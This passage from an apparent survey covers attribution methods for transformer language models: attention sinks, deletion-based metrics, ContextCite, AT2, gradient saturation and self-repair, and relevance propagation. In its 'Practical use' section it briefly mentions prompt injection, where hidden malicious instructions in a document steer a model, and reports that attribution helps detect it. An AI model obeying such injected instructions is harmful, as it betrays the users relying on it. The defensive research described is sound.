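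$$0.75^{32} \approx 0.0001$$

Rollout would then assign 99.99% of the importance to the first token, whatever the prompt was about. Abnar and Zuidema had warned that both of their methods would favour early tokens in models with a mask, and they suggested correcting for the number of positions that can attend to each token. This would account for the mask but not for the sink, which gets far more attention than its position explains.

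Models depend on their attention sinks, so the stripe these produce in the map isn't simply an error. Su and colleagues report that performance collapses if a program discards the first tokens from memory during long texts. Shi and colleagues found that weakening the sink moderately improved results on several benchmarks, but they advise against eliminating it. The stripe shows almost nothing about which words shaped an answer, though the head may still need the sink to absorb unused attention.

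Some recent models provide another place for it. GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash add a learned term to the attention calculation that absorbs attention in place of a token. One way to do this is to put an extra constant in the denominator of the softmax:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{m\le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The weights on real tokens can then sum to much less than 1, and a nearly dark row in the attention map correctly shows that the head is copying little. LongCat-Flash instead adds training objectives that discourage sinks.

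Qwen3-Next multiplies the output of attention by a gate that depends on the input. When the gate is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, so it no longer needs a sink. But its attention weights still sum to 1, and they may be spread over meaningful words even then. A heat map that leaves out the gate can therefore look cleaner than one of Llama and still highlight words that contribute almost nothing to the head's gated output.

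## Deletion tests on large language models

A tidy attention map can still highlight words that had no effect on the model's output. The most common way to check an attribution is to delete part of the prompt and see how the output changes. Some researchers use deletion to grade attributions from attention or gradients, and others compute attributions directly from the deletions. With large language models, the deleted parts are usually whole sentences or passages, known as sources, because someone checking an answer against a long document mainly needs to know which sentence to read.

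### Four measures

DeYoung and colleagues (2020) built two measures into ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. Let $p(Y\mid X)$ be the probability of the output $Y$ given the whole input $X$, and let $T$ be the sources with the highest scores. Comprehensiveness is the loss from deleting $T$, and sufficiency is the loss from keeping only $T$:

$$\text{comp} = p(Y\mid X) - p(Y\mid X\setminus T), \qquad \text{suff} = p(Y\mid X) - p(Y\mid T)$$

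Good scores make comprehensiveness large and sufficiency close to zero. The top-$k$ drop is comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale, which suits long answers because their probabilities are products of many numbers below 1:

$$\text{drop}_k = \log p(Y\mid X) - \log p(Y\mid X\setminus T_k)$$

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores and not only the highest. Park and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for tracing predictions back to training examples. It requires many random deletions. For each one, let $v_i$ be 1 if source $i$ stays and 0 if it goes, and let $f(v)$ be the probability of the original output. The sum of the remaining scores $\tau_i$ serves as a prediction, and the LDS is the rank correlation $\rho$ between predictions and actual probabilities:

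$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{f(v^{(j)})\big\}_j,\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_i \tau_i v_i^{(j)}\big\}_j\Big)$$

Suppose a prompt has three sources, and the answer depends heavily on source A, somewhat on B and hardly at all on C. One method scores A, B and C as 4, 2 and 1, and another scores them as 1, 2 and 4.

| Sources kept | Probability of the answer | Sum of good scores | Sum of bad scores |
|---|---|---|---|
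| A, B, C | 0.90 | 7 | 7 |
| A, B | 0.88 | 6 | 3 |
| A, C | 0.60 | 5 | 5 |
| A | 0.55 | 4 | 1 |
| B, C | 0.20 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 0.18 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.06 | 1 | 4 |
| none | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting A, the good method's top source, gives a comprehensiveness of 0.70 and a top-1 drop of 1.50. Deleting C, the bad method's top source, gives 0.02 on both. Sufficiency is 0.35 for A alone and 0.84 for C alone. The good method's scores have an LDS of 1 because their sums rank all eight rows correctly.

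The bad scores rank the sources in reverse order but still get an LDS of 0.57, because they are all positive and keeping more sources tends to raise the probability. Giving every source the same score would get 0.88. This inflation shrinks in long prompts. If only two of 98 sentences mattered, and mattered equally, predictions from identical scores would have a correlation of about 0.14 with the true effects. An LDS therefore means little without the number of sources and the LDS of a trivial method.

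### ContextCite: scores fitted to random deletions

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses random deletions to compute attribution scores, not only to grade them. It deletes each sentence of the context with probability ½, runs the model on the remaining text and records the probability of the original answer. After repeating this at least 32 times, it converts the probabilities to log odds and uses LASSO to fit a linear model whose coefficients, one per sentence, are the attribution scores. LASSO pushes most coefficients to zero, on the assumption that an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. The method is related to LIME; it removes sentences outright and gives every deletion equal weight.

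Because of this assumption, the method can work with fewer runs than there are sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences were responsible for most of the answer, and the effect of removing both was nearly equal to the sum of their separate effects.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini, using questions about Wikipedia articles (TyDi QA), questions that require several documents (HotpotQA) and news summaries (CNN DailyMail). With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat four other methods: leave-one-out, the size of the gradient, text similarity, and attention averaged over all heads and layers. Averaged attention came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi, so a good result on one model doesn't show that attention will work on another.

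In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) measured an LDS of 0.97, 0.87 and 0.94 for ContextCite on the same three datasets with Llama 3 8B. AttriBoT, a fast approximation of leave-one-out, reached 0.88, 0.76 and 0.85. These values are high for a method that only adds up scores, since Leemann and colleagues proved that transformers cannot match additive models on all texts. But the proof concerns words, and ContextCite's LDS also fell when Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the method to single words. They suggest that words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do.

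ContextCite's main drawback is its cost, since every new answer needs at least 32 more runs of the model.

### AT2: one coefficient per attention head

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, looked for a way to predict the effects of deleting parts of a prompt without deleting anything from that prompt. Attention weights are a natural candidate because the model already computes them, but averaging them across heads counts every head equally. In one prompt about an American football game, Phi-3.5-mini correctly answered that a kicker's shortest field goal was 21 yards and then listed all three distances. One head in layer 19 attended to the three distances in the text, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to apparently unrelated words.

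Their method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), learns how far to rely on each head. Let $\bar a_i^{l,h}$ be the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to all the tokens of source $i$, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The score of the source is

$$\tau_i = \sum_{l,h}\theta_{l,h}\,\bar a_i^{l,h}$$

with one coefficient $\theta_{l,h}$ per head. Suppose one head gives source A 0.6 of its attention and source B 0.1, and another head gives them 0.1 and 0.8. The average ranks B first, with 0.45 against 0.35. If the coefficients are 1 for the first head and 0.1 for the second, A gets 0.61 and B gets 0.18.

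The coefficients come from 32 random deletions on each of 2,000 training examples. Training starts from equal coefficients, which reproduce averaged attention, and adjusts them to maximize the correlation between the summed scores and the log odds of the original output. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Fitting a separate ContextCite-style model to each answer takes at least 32 runs, so AT2 requires less computation overall after about 2,000 answers. Scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run, even if the program has to recompute the attention weights.

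Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on two tasks, using 400 examples from each dataset. They used both single tokens and whole sentences as sources, and measured the top-5 drop and the LDS.

| | Provided context | The model's own thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B |
| Test datasets | CNN DailyMail, HotpotQA, Natural Questions, MS MARCO | DROP, Global Opinions QA |
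| General training data | Dolly 15k (instructions) | AGIEval (law, logic and mathematics problems) |

In the second task, the model writes out its reasoning before giving a final response, and the attribution covers sentences of the reasoning as well as any text in the prompt. In both tasks, AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and the gradient method. It performed about as well as a separate model fitted to each answer using a substantial number of deletions. Coefficients learned from the general training data did about as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients learned on tokens also worked for sentences.

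Averaged attention did badly on Phi-3.5-mini, but AT2 did well with the same attention weights, so much of the problem was counting all heads equally. This fits evidence that some heads, known as retrieval heads, specialise in copying information from the context. Attention weights contain usable information about which sources matter, at least in models of this size, but they don't show which heads are reliable. AT2 needs tens of thousands of deletions to learn that.

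The coefficients also don't describe how the model produced an answer. Suppose two heads always attend to the same words, but only one of them copies anything that affects the output. Their attention weights are identical, so the fit can't distinguish them, and the head with no effect may get as large a coefficient as the other. Each coefficient is also the same for every prompt, even if the head matters for names and is useless for dates. In Phi-3.5-mini the large coefficients cluster in the middle layers, whereas in the other two models they are spread over all layers. Because a coefficient measures how well a head's attention predicts deletions, and finding out what a head does requires changing it, this pattern isn't enough to conclude that Phi retrieves information in its middle layers.

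The last experiment tested whether AT2 could improve a model's answers, rather than predict the effects of deletions. Each HotpotQA question comes with two passages that contain the answer and several that do not. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had the model answer once, kept only the passages with the highest scores and had it answer again. Over 4,000 questions, the new answers matched the correct ones better for every model they tried. AT2, which had learned its coefficients from HotpotQA for this experiment, helped more than averaged attention or a separate fit with 32 deletions per question. The scores come from the first answer, so pruning can only help if the model had found the right passages and the others distracted it. If it had relied on the wrong passages, pruning would keep those.

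### What deletion can miss

Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of those that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a text that introduces John, then Charlie, and then mentions that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" seems to refer to John. The score for the deleted sentence then partly reflects a false claim that the deletion created. AT2 hides tokens from the attention heads instead of cutting them out of the text, but "he" still seems to refer to John when the sentence about Charlie is hidden.

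Tests that count changed predictions don't work on models that hardly respond to the input. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) masked the words that an explanation had marked as important and checked whether this changed the model's predicted label. Before fine-tuning, the Llama and Mistral models they used performed close to chance on a three-label inference task. Some gave the same label whatever the input, so masking even the truly important words couldn't change their predictions. After the models were fine-tuned on the task, the same explanation methods got better faithfulness results, so a low result may be caused by the model rather than the explanation method.

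When evidence is repeated, leave-one-out can make a different error and give every copy a score of zero. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) reports that this makes leave-one-out's choice of sentences drift towards random. A similar problem arises inside the network, where other parts can compensate for a missing one (self-repair).

Random deletions cope better, because they sometimes remove every copy. Suppose a context contains the same fact twice, and the answer has a probability of 0.9 if either copy remains and 0.1 if neither does, or 2.2 and −2.2 in log odds. When a given copy is present, the value is always 2.2. When it is absent, the value is 2.2 half the time and −2.2 the other half, an average of 0. Before any shrinkage by LASSO, each copy therefore gets a score of 2.2. With five copies, the other four are all missing only once in 16 deletions, and the score falls to

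$$\frac{4.4}{2^4} \approx 0.28$$

A set of 32 deletions would remove all five copies only once on average, so the fit might miss the effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected ContextCite to have trouble with repeated information. Shapley values, which *Shapley Context Pruning* recommends, would give each copy $4.4/5 = 0.88$. But the top-1 drop can't measure any of these improvements. If a method correctly ranks one of the copies first, deleting that copy changes nothing, so the method scores the same as one that ranks an irrelevant sentence first.

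A model may still have the information in a passage after the passage is deleted from the prompt, because it learned the material in training. Trinh and colleagues compared attributions for passages from cybersecurity documents before and after fine-tuning three models on those documents. Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which searches long contexts with leave-one-out scores, tended to fall once the model had learned the material. The overlap between the old and new rankings was 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. When they adapted these methods and a fourth, TokenShapley, to judge whether the model had already learned a passage, none was right more than 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

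A model that has learned a fact through fine-tuning may depend less on reading it, so a low score for a supporting passage can correctly predict that deleting the passage will have little effect. Trinh and colleagues hold that the passage should keep its score after fine-tuning, which is too strict a requirement. However, a low score does not show that the passage is irrelevant or that the model did not use it.

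Replacing a fact in a passage is a better test of whether the model used it than deleting the passage. If the model also remembers a date given in the passage, deleting the passage may leave the answer unchanged. But if the model repeats a new date that was substituted into the passage, it must have read it there. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran this test on five Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from memory rather than the passages. Leave-one-out barely separated the two groups, with an AUROC of 0.541 to 0.667. AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a random case from one group above a random case from the other, so 0.5 is guessing. Comparing the model's predictions for the disputed token with and without the passages did better, averaging 0.79, but Abbas and colleagues say that even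 this measures what the model knew rather than what it used.

Replacement also has flaws. When dates were moved by 2 to 5 years, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered from memory in 4.6% of cases. When they were moved by 120 to 200 years, it did so in 16.3%, presumably because the new dates were implausible. The 14-billion-parameter model often detected the change, and in about a quarter of cases its answer included the false value, the value from memory and an objection to the source. The share of answers from memory also rose with model size within the Qwen family, from 1.2% to 13.3%. If this trend continues in larger models, deletion tests will become less and less informative about which passages the models used.

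### Disagreement between methods and between metrics

The flaws of any one test matter more because attribution methods often rank the same words differently. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP. DeepLIFT measures how each unit's activity differs from its activity on a baseline input. In a BiLSTM like Jain and Wallace's, the average Kendall's $\tau$ between methods was 0.43, excluding pairs of methods that are similar by design. In DistilBERT it was 0.11, which means that two methods put a pair of words in the same order about 55% of the time. The methods agreed less on tasks with two texts than on tasks with one.

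Neely and colleagues do not take this disagreement as proof that most of the methods are bad, because several different rankings may each capture part of what a model does, and nobody knows which word in a contradiction matters more. But when the rankings differ this much, the explanation depends largely on which method is chosen, so users need an independent test to choose one.

Deletion metrics are not fully independent of the methods they evaluate. A method fitted to random deletions has an advantage on the LDS, and leave-one-out has one on the top-1 drop. Trinh and colleagues therefore added a measure based on correct answers, which combines the share of the context's benefit that the top-ranked source restores on its own with the share lost when that source is removed.

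| Method | LDS, Llama 3 8B | Correct answers, Llama 3 8B | LDS, Qwen3 32B | Correct answers, Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| AttriBoT | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| TracLLM | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| TokenShapley | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

ContextCite leads on the LDS, and TracLLM leads on correct answers. These results are not directly comparable, because the LDS values come from TyDi QA and the correct-answer results come from multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. But AT2 has the same advantage as ContextCite, because its training target closely resembles the tests on which it beat gradients and averaged attention. Its HotpotQA result, which depends on correct answers, is therefore better evidence than its LDS that its scores are useful.

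A less obvious bias affects "soft" metrics, which keep each word with a probability equal to its score instead of deleting a fixed set. Soft sufficiency measures how close the output stays to the original. With $\Delta$ as the distance between the original output distribution and the one after deletion, and $\Delta_0$ as the distance when every word is blank, it is

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0-\Delta)}{\Delta_0}$$

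Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that a method with higher scores overall keeps more words, and that this alone can keep the output close to the original. Their remedy is to raise every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen for each method so that all methods keep the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ words:

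$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 keep 1.8 words on average. Squaring them gives 0.64, 0.36 and 0.16, which leaves their order unchanged but lowers the average to 1.16 words. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and report the area under the curve. The table shows their results for film reviews (IMDb) with Llama-3.1-8B. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with the similarity of queries and keys. Value Zeroing blanks one token's value vector at a time.

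| Method | Words kept | Soft sufficiency | With equal shares kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Attention, last layer | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

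Random scores ranked second under the original metric but rank last with equal shares. Attention rises from seventh to first, and Value Zeroing from last to second. This makes any earlier ranking based on the original metric suspect. Even with equal shares, the best method beats random scores by only 0.052. Averaged over five datasets, DeepLIFT ranks first in sufficiency and Grad-ELLM ranks seventh of nine.

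The results on the corrected version of comprehensiveness are less convincing. Grad-ELLM has the highest average for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.919 against 0.887 for DeepLIFT, but most of that lead comes from a single dataset of yes-or-no questions. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM ranks fourth, behind Value Zeroing, attention and DeepLIFT. Huang and Chan also gave Grad-ELLM an advantage by choosing the number of layers that did best on these metrics for each model and dataset. In Llama-3.1-70B, random scores still beat DeepLIFT, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Either these methods are poor at finding everything that matters in a large model, or the test doesn't reliably detect when they do.

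Results also depend on whether the attention weights can change after a deletion. Huang and Chan repeated the tests with the attention weights frozen at their original values, so that a deletion could change only the content that heads copy. Several methods then consistently outperformed raw attention, which suggests that some words with high attention weights contribute little content. The ordinary test is the relevant one for a user who wants to know what would happen if a sentence were missing, because the attention weights would change in that case too.

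### Practical use

Attribution can be useful even if every metric is flawed, as long as it helps people do something they could not do as well without it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two tasks of this kind. Llama-3-8B was substantially better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones when they showed it only the sources with the highest scores instead of the whole context. They also tested prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in a document. A person could easily overlook one such sentence in a long article, but ContextCite ranked the injected text as the most influential source in more than 95% of cases.

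Such results may not carry over to rarer problems. Abbas and colleagues tried to use their best signal to flag citations attached to answers that the model had produced from memory. Because such answers are uncommon, the flags were not accurate enough to act on.

These applications help people deal with a particular document or answer. Saliency methods have had few successes at the more ambitious goal of learning something new about a model. A heat map describes one input, so it gives little basis for predicting behaviour on very different inputs. Someone who wants to know which words trigger a behaviour could also run the model on many test inputs and look for a pattern, and it is unclear whether heat maps add much to that.

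Casper and colleagues (2023) planted a fault in image classifiers, so that a small trigger in the picture changed the prediction, and tested whether attribution methods could find it. Fifteen of the 16 methods usually did worse than a blank map at matching the trigger's location. The test was harsh, since a map that marked only one correct pixel would have beaten the blank one, and a map can point a person to the trigger without outlining it exactly.

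Ziegler and colleagues (2022) gave people token attributions for a text classifier. People used the attributions to decide which words to change to fool the classifier, and exposed errors that the developers did not know about. This is a rare example of attributions helping people discover something new about a language model. But the technique took a lot of human work, and people found only failures close to the texts they started from. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that it would be difficult to scale.

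## Gradient signals inside large language models

In one of Huang and Chan's deletion tests on Llama-3.1-70B, random scores beat several gradient methods. Part of the reason may be how a program computes a gradient. It starts at the output and works backwards through the layers, multiplying by the slope of each operation. If one slope is close to zero, everything that feeds into that operation gets a score close to zero along that path, however important it was. In a transformer, the softmax, the normalisation layers and the multiplication of two computed quantities all distort the result. The scores also depend on the chosen baseline and the output being explained.

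### Flat regions of the softmax

Let $z$ be the output, $s_j$ the attention score of token $j$ and $a_j$ its attention weight. Let $g_j = \partial z/\partial a_j$ be the rate at which the output rises as token $j$ gets more weight. Raising one score raises that token's weight and lowers all the others, and the sum of these effects is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_j} = a_j\sum_{k\neq j} a_k\,(g_j-g_k)$$

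Each term in the gradient contains the product of two attention weights, so the gradient almost disappears when one token has nearly all the attention. With two tokens and scores of 10 and 0, the first token's weight is 0.99995, and its slope with respect to the first score is only 0.000045. If a different prompt lowered that score to −10, the weight would fall by 0.9999, but a linear estimate from the slope gives a fall of only 0.0009.

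Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that this saturation hides important parts of real models. They studied activation patching, which measures a component's importance by replacing its activity with its activity on a reference prompt. Each replacement needs its own run, and a prompt of 1,024 tokens involves 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these replacements from two forward runs and one backward pass, by multiplying each change in activity by a gradient. In the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia, these estimates missed many important queries and keys. To correct for this, Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax exactly with the new query or key and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. This adds less computation than two forward runs.

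### Softmax self-repair

The gradient also disappears when $g_j$ and $g_k$ are equal. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe a head with attention weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0) on three tokens whose values are the numbers 1, 1 and 0. Its output is 1. If the head's output is also the output to be explained, $g_j$ is simply the value of token $j$, and the gradient for the first score is

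$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_1} = 0.5\,\big[\,0.5\,(1-1) + 0\,(1-0)\,\big] = 0$$

The second score has the same gradient. Removing either score alone doesn't change the output, because the softmax moves the weight to the other token, which has the same value. Edin and colleagues call this compensation attention self-repair. Removing both scores moves the attention to the third token, and the output falls from 1 to 0.

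The general condition concerns the tokens whose weights exceed some small threshold $\varepsilon$. If $g$ is the same for all of them, the gradient for any of their scores satisfies

$$\left|\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_j}\right| \le \varepsilon\, a_j \sum_{k:\,a_k\le\varepsilon} |g_j-g_k|$$

The gradient is zero if extra attention to any of the tokens would change the output at the same rate, even if their value vectors differ. In practice the rates are only approximately equal, so the gradient is small but not zero.

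The two tokens still get credit for the values they supply, since the gradient for each value is its attention weight, 0.5. But the credit for directing attention to them disappears. Suppose a document names a company twice and a question asks who employs John. A head that attends to both mentions passes credit to the company's name, but little or none to the words in the question that directed its attention there.

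Self-repair is a form of saturation, because the two tokens together hold nearly all the attention. When a single token saturates the softmax, removing its score reveals its importance, but here both scores must be removed together. Recomputing the softmax for one key at a time therefore doesn't solve the problem, but recomputing it for a new query can, because a query affects all the scores at once.

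Edin and colleagues looked for real cases by taking the most important 1% of attention weights and keeping those where several tokens had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal $g$. They found such cases in every input, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. Removing the two largest scores together generally had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately. This confirms the mechanism in real models, but the counts depend on the thresholds, and the comparison covers only cases chosen because they roughly met the condition.

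### Self-repair elsewhere in the network

The softmax compensates within a single head, but later parts of the network can also compensate for a missing head. Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct effect, the term it adds to that logit. If a head adds 0.5 and replacing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. They found this compensation for many heads in later layers, across several model families including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama.

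Some of the compensation comes from the last normalisation layer, which divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains grows. With $D$ as the head's direct effect, and a replacement that contributes nothing, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} - \frac{S}{S'}\,D$$

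For a logit of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough figure.

Some neurons also compensate, by partly cancelling what earlier components wrote. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons do much of this cancelling, and they differ from prompt to prompt. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that compensated most for one head made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. There are also backup heads, which start copying a name when the heads that normally copy it are missing.

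Compensation varies so much between tokens that no fixed correction factor would work, and removing a useful head sometimes even improves the prediction. Rushing and Nanda warn that some self-repair may be a side effect of putting the model into states that no text would produce. For instance, replacing a head's output with zeros can greatly change the norm of the residual stream.

Gradient estimates can also miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −0.99, an error of 10%, the estimated total is 0.01 instead of 0.1. Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking a layer that causes the cancellation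 reveals the component's effect. In their Pythia-12B test, however, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax.

### Normalisation, products and baselines

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) proved that normalisation makes gradient-times-input scores cancel almost completely. Doubling the whole input to a normalisation layer would leave its output unchanged if the layer did not include a small constant to prevent division by zero. The sum of these scores measures the effect of scaling the whole input, so it is close to zero.

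Gradient times input can produce scores that sum to zero even when the output is not zero. For example, a simplified layer might divide two numbers by the length of the vector they form. The inputs 3 and 4 have a length of 5, so the outputs are 0.6 and 0.8. For the first output, gradient times input gives the two inputs scores of 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to zero. The second score is negative because increasing the second input makes the first output smaller.

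Multiplication, by contrast, inflates the scores. A transformer multiplies queries by keys, attention weights by values and, in many recent models, two branches of the feed-forward block. Edin and colleagues give the example of an input of 3 that a model turns into a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to zero would remove all 180, but gradient times input gives 360, because it counts the full 180 once through the query and again through the key. A product of three such factors would triple the score.

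Gradient times input also implicitly compares each word's embedding with a vector of zeros. Edin and colleagues use the embedding of a blank space instead and multiply the gradient by the difference between the two embeddings. Activation patching takes its baseline from a reference prompt, such as "The capital of Italy is" for "The capital of France is". This baseline is a realistic input, unlike the artificial inputs along the path of integrated gradients. But the scores then reflect only the differences between the two prompts. The word "capital" is the same in both, so its embedding gets a score of zero even though the model could hardly name Paris without it.

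### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) replaces the ordinary backward pass with rules that share out the output. It starts with the output's value, called its relevance, and each layer divides the relevance it receives among its inputs, ideally without losing any. In a linear layer with weights $W_{ij}$, each input gets a share in proportion to the term it contributed:

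$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i W_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k W_{kj}}\,R_j$$

Ali and colleagues extended LRP to transformers by holding the attention weights and each normalisation layer's divisor constant during the backward pass. Attention and normalisation then become linear, so the rule above applies. A programmer only needs to block the gradient through those two quantities and compute gradient times input as usual. In the normalisation example, the scores become 0.6 and 0, which sum to the output.

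Ali and colleagues tested this method, often called TransformerLRP, by replacing every word in a text with an unknown-word marker, then restoring the highest-scoring words first. The table gives the area under the curve of the correct class's probability as words are restored, for two sets of film reviews.

| Method | IMDb | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.708 | 0.712 |
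| Rollout | 0.738 | 0.713 |
| Gradient times input | 0.920 | 0.847 |
| Frozen attention only | 0.911 | 0.855 |
| Frozen normalisation only | 0.935 | 0.907 |
| Both frozen | 0.939 | 0.908 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from freezing the normalisation. Freezing the attention weights has a clear drawback, because a word that affects the output only by directing attention gets no relevance. In the example about John's employer, the words in the question would get no relevance through that head.

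Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, send relevance through the attention weights too. Where the model multiplies two quantities, AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each, which prevents the double counting. At the softmax, it converts the relevance of the weights into relevance for the scores:

$$R_{s_j} = s_j\Big(R_{a_j} - a_j\sum_k R_{a_k}\Big)$$

The scores then pass half their relevance to the queries and half to the keys. Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP was more faithful than alternative methods on models including LLaMa 2 and Mixtral 8x7b.

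The softmax rule is gradient times input written differently, so self-repair affects AttnLRP as well. In the head with weights (0.5, 0.5, 0), suppose the output has a relevance of 1. The two value vectors get 0.25 each, and so do the two attention weights. For the first score, the bracket in the rule is $0.25 - 0.5\times0.5 = 0$. This loses the half of the relevance that should have explained where the head attended.

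LRP needs rules for other layers too. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions of LRP for transformers had no rule for the activation functions in the feed-forward blocks, which usually pass relevance through unchanged. *Revisiting LRP* adds that these methods ignored the signals that mark each token's position, and so lost the relevance that belonged to word order.

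### GIM's three changes to the backward pass

Edin and colleagues combine three changes in Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM). GIM freezes the normalisation factors, as TransformerLRP does, and divides the gradient by two at each of the three kinds of multiplication, which matches AttnLRP's equal split. The third change, which is new, addresses self-repair. During the backward pass, GIM recomputes each softmax with the attention scores divided by a temperature of 2, which spreads the weights more evenly. More tokens then have a noticeable weight, and they are less likely to all affect the output at the same rate.

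For example, scores of 4, 4 and 0 give weights of about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009. With values of 1, 1 and 0, the gradient for each leading score is 0.0045. At a temperature of 2, the weights are 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063, and the gradient calculated from them is 0.030. If both leading scores drop to 0, the output falls by 0.32. The ordinary gradient predicts a fall of 0.04, and the modified gradient predicts 0.24.

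Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and six datasets covering question answering, fact checking, sentiment and hate speech. They measured comprehensiveness, the effect of deleting the top-ranked words, and sufficiency, the effect of keeping only those words. The table shows comprehensiveness averaged over the six datasets, where higher is better. No version of AttnLRP existed for Gemma.

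| Model | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.14 | 0.55 | – | 0.56 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.08 | 0.32 | – | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

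GIM and AttnLRP had similar scores on the Llama and Qwen models, and both did far better than integrated gradients. Over the five models that allow a comparison, average comprehensiveness was 0.692 for GIM and 0.686 for AttnLRP. GIM had a clearer lead on sufficiency, where lower is better, with 0.36 against 0.39 for AttnLRP. Integrated gradients averaged 0.58.

Edin and colleagues also removed the changes one at a time on five of the models. These are the averages over the five models and six datasets, with plain gradient times input for comparison.

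| Version | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the higher temperature | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without frozen normalisation | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without division by two | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.38 | 0.60 |

The higher temperature contributes least. On Qwen-2.5 1.5B, results were often better without it, although Edin and colleagues conclude that every component contributes meaningfully. They chose the temperature using two of the six datasets and one of the tested models. Softmax self-repair occurs, but these results suggest it explains only a small part of why gradients rank words badly. Double counting and normalisation seem to matter much more, and correcting only one of them loses much of the benefit.

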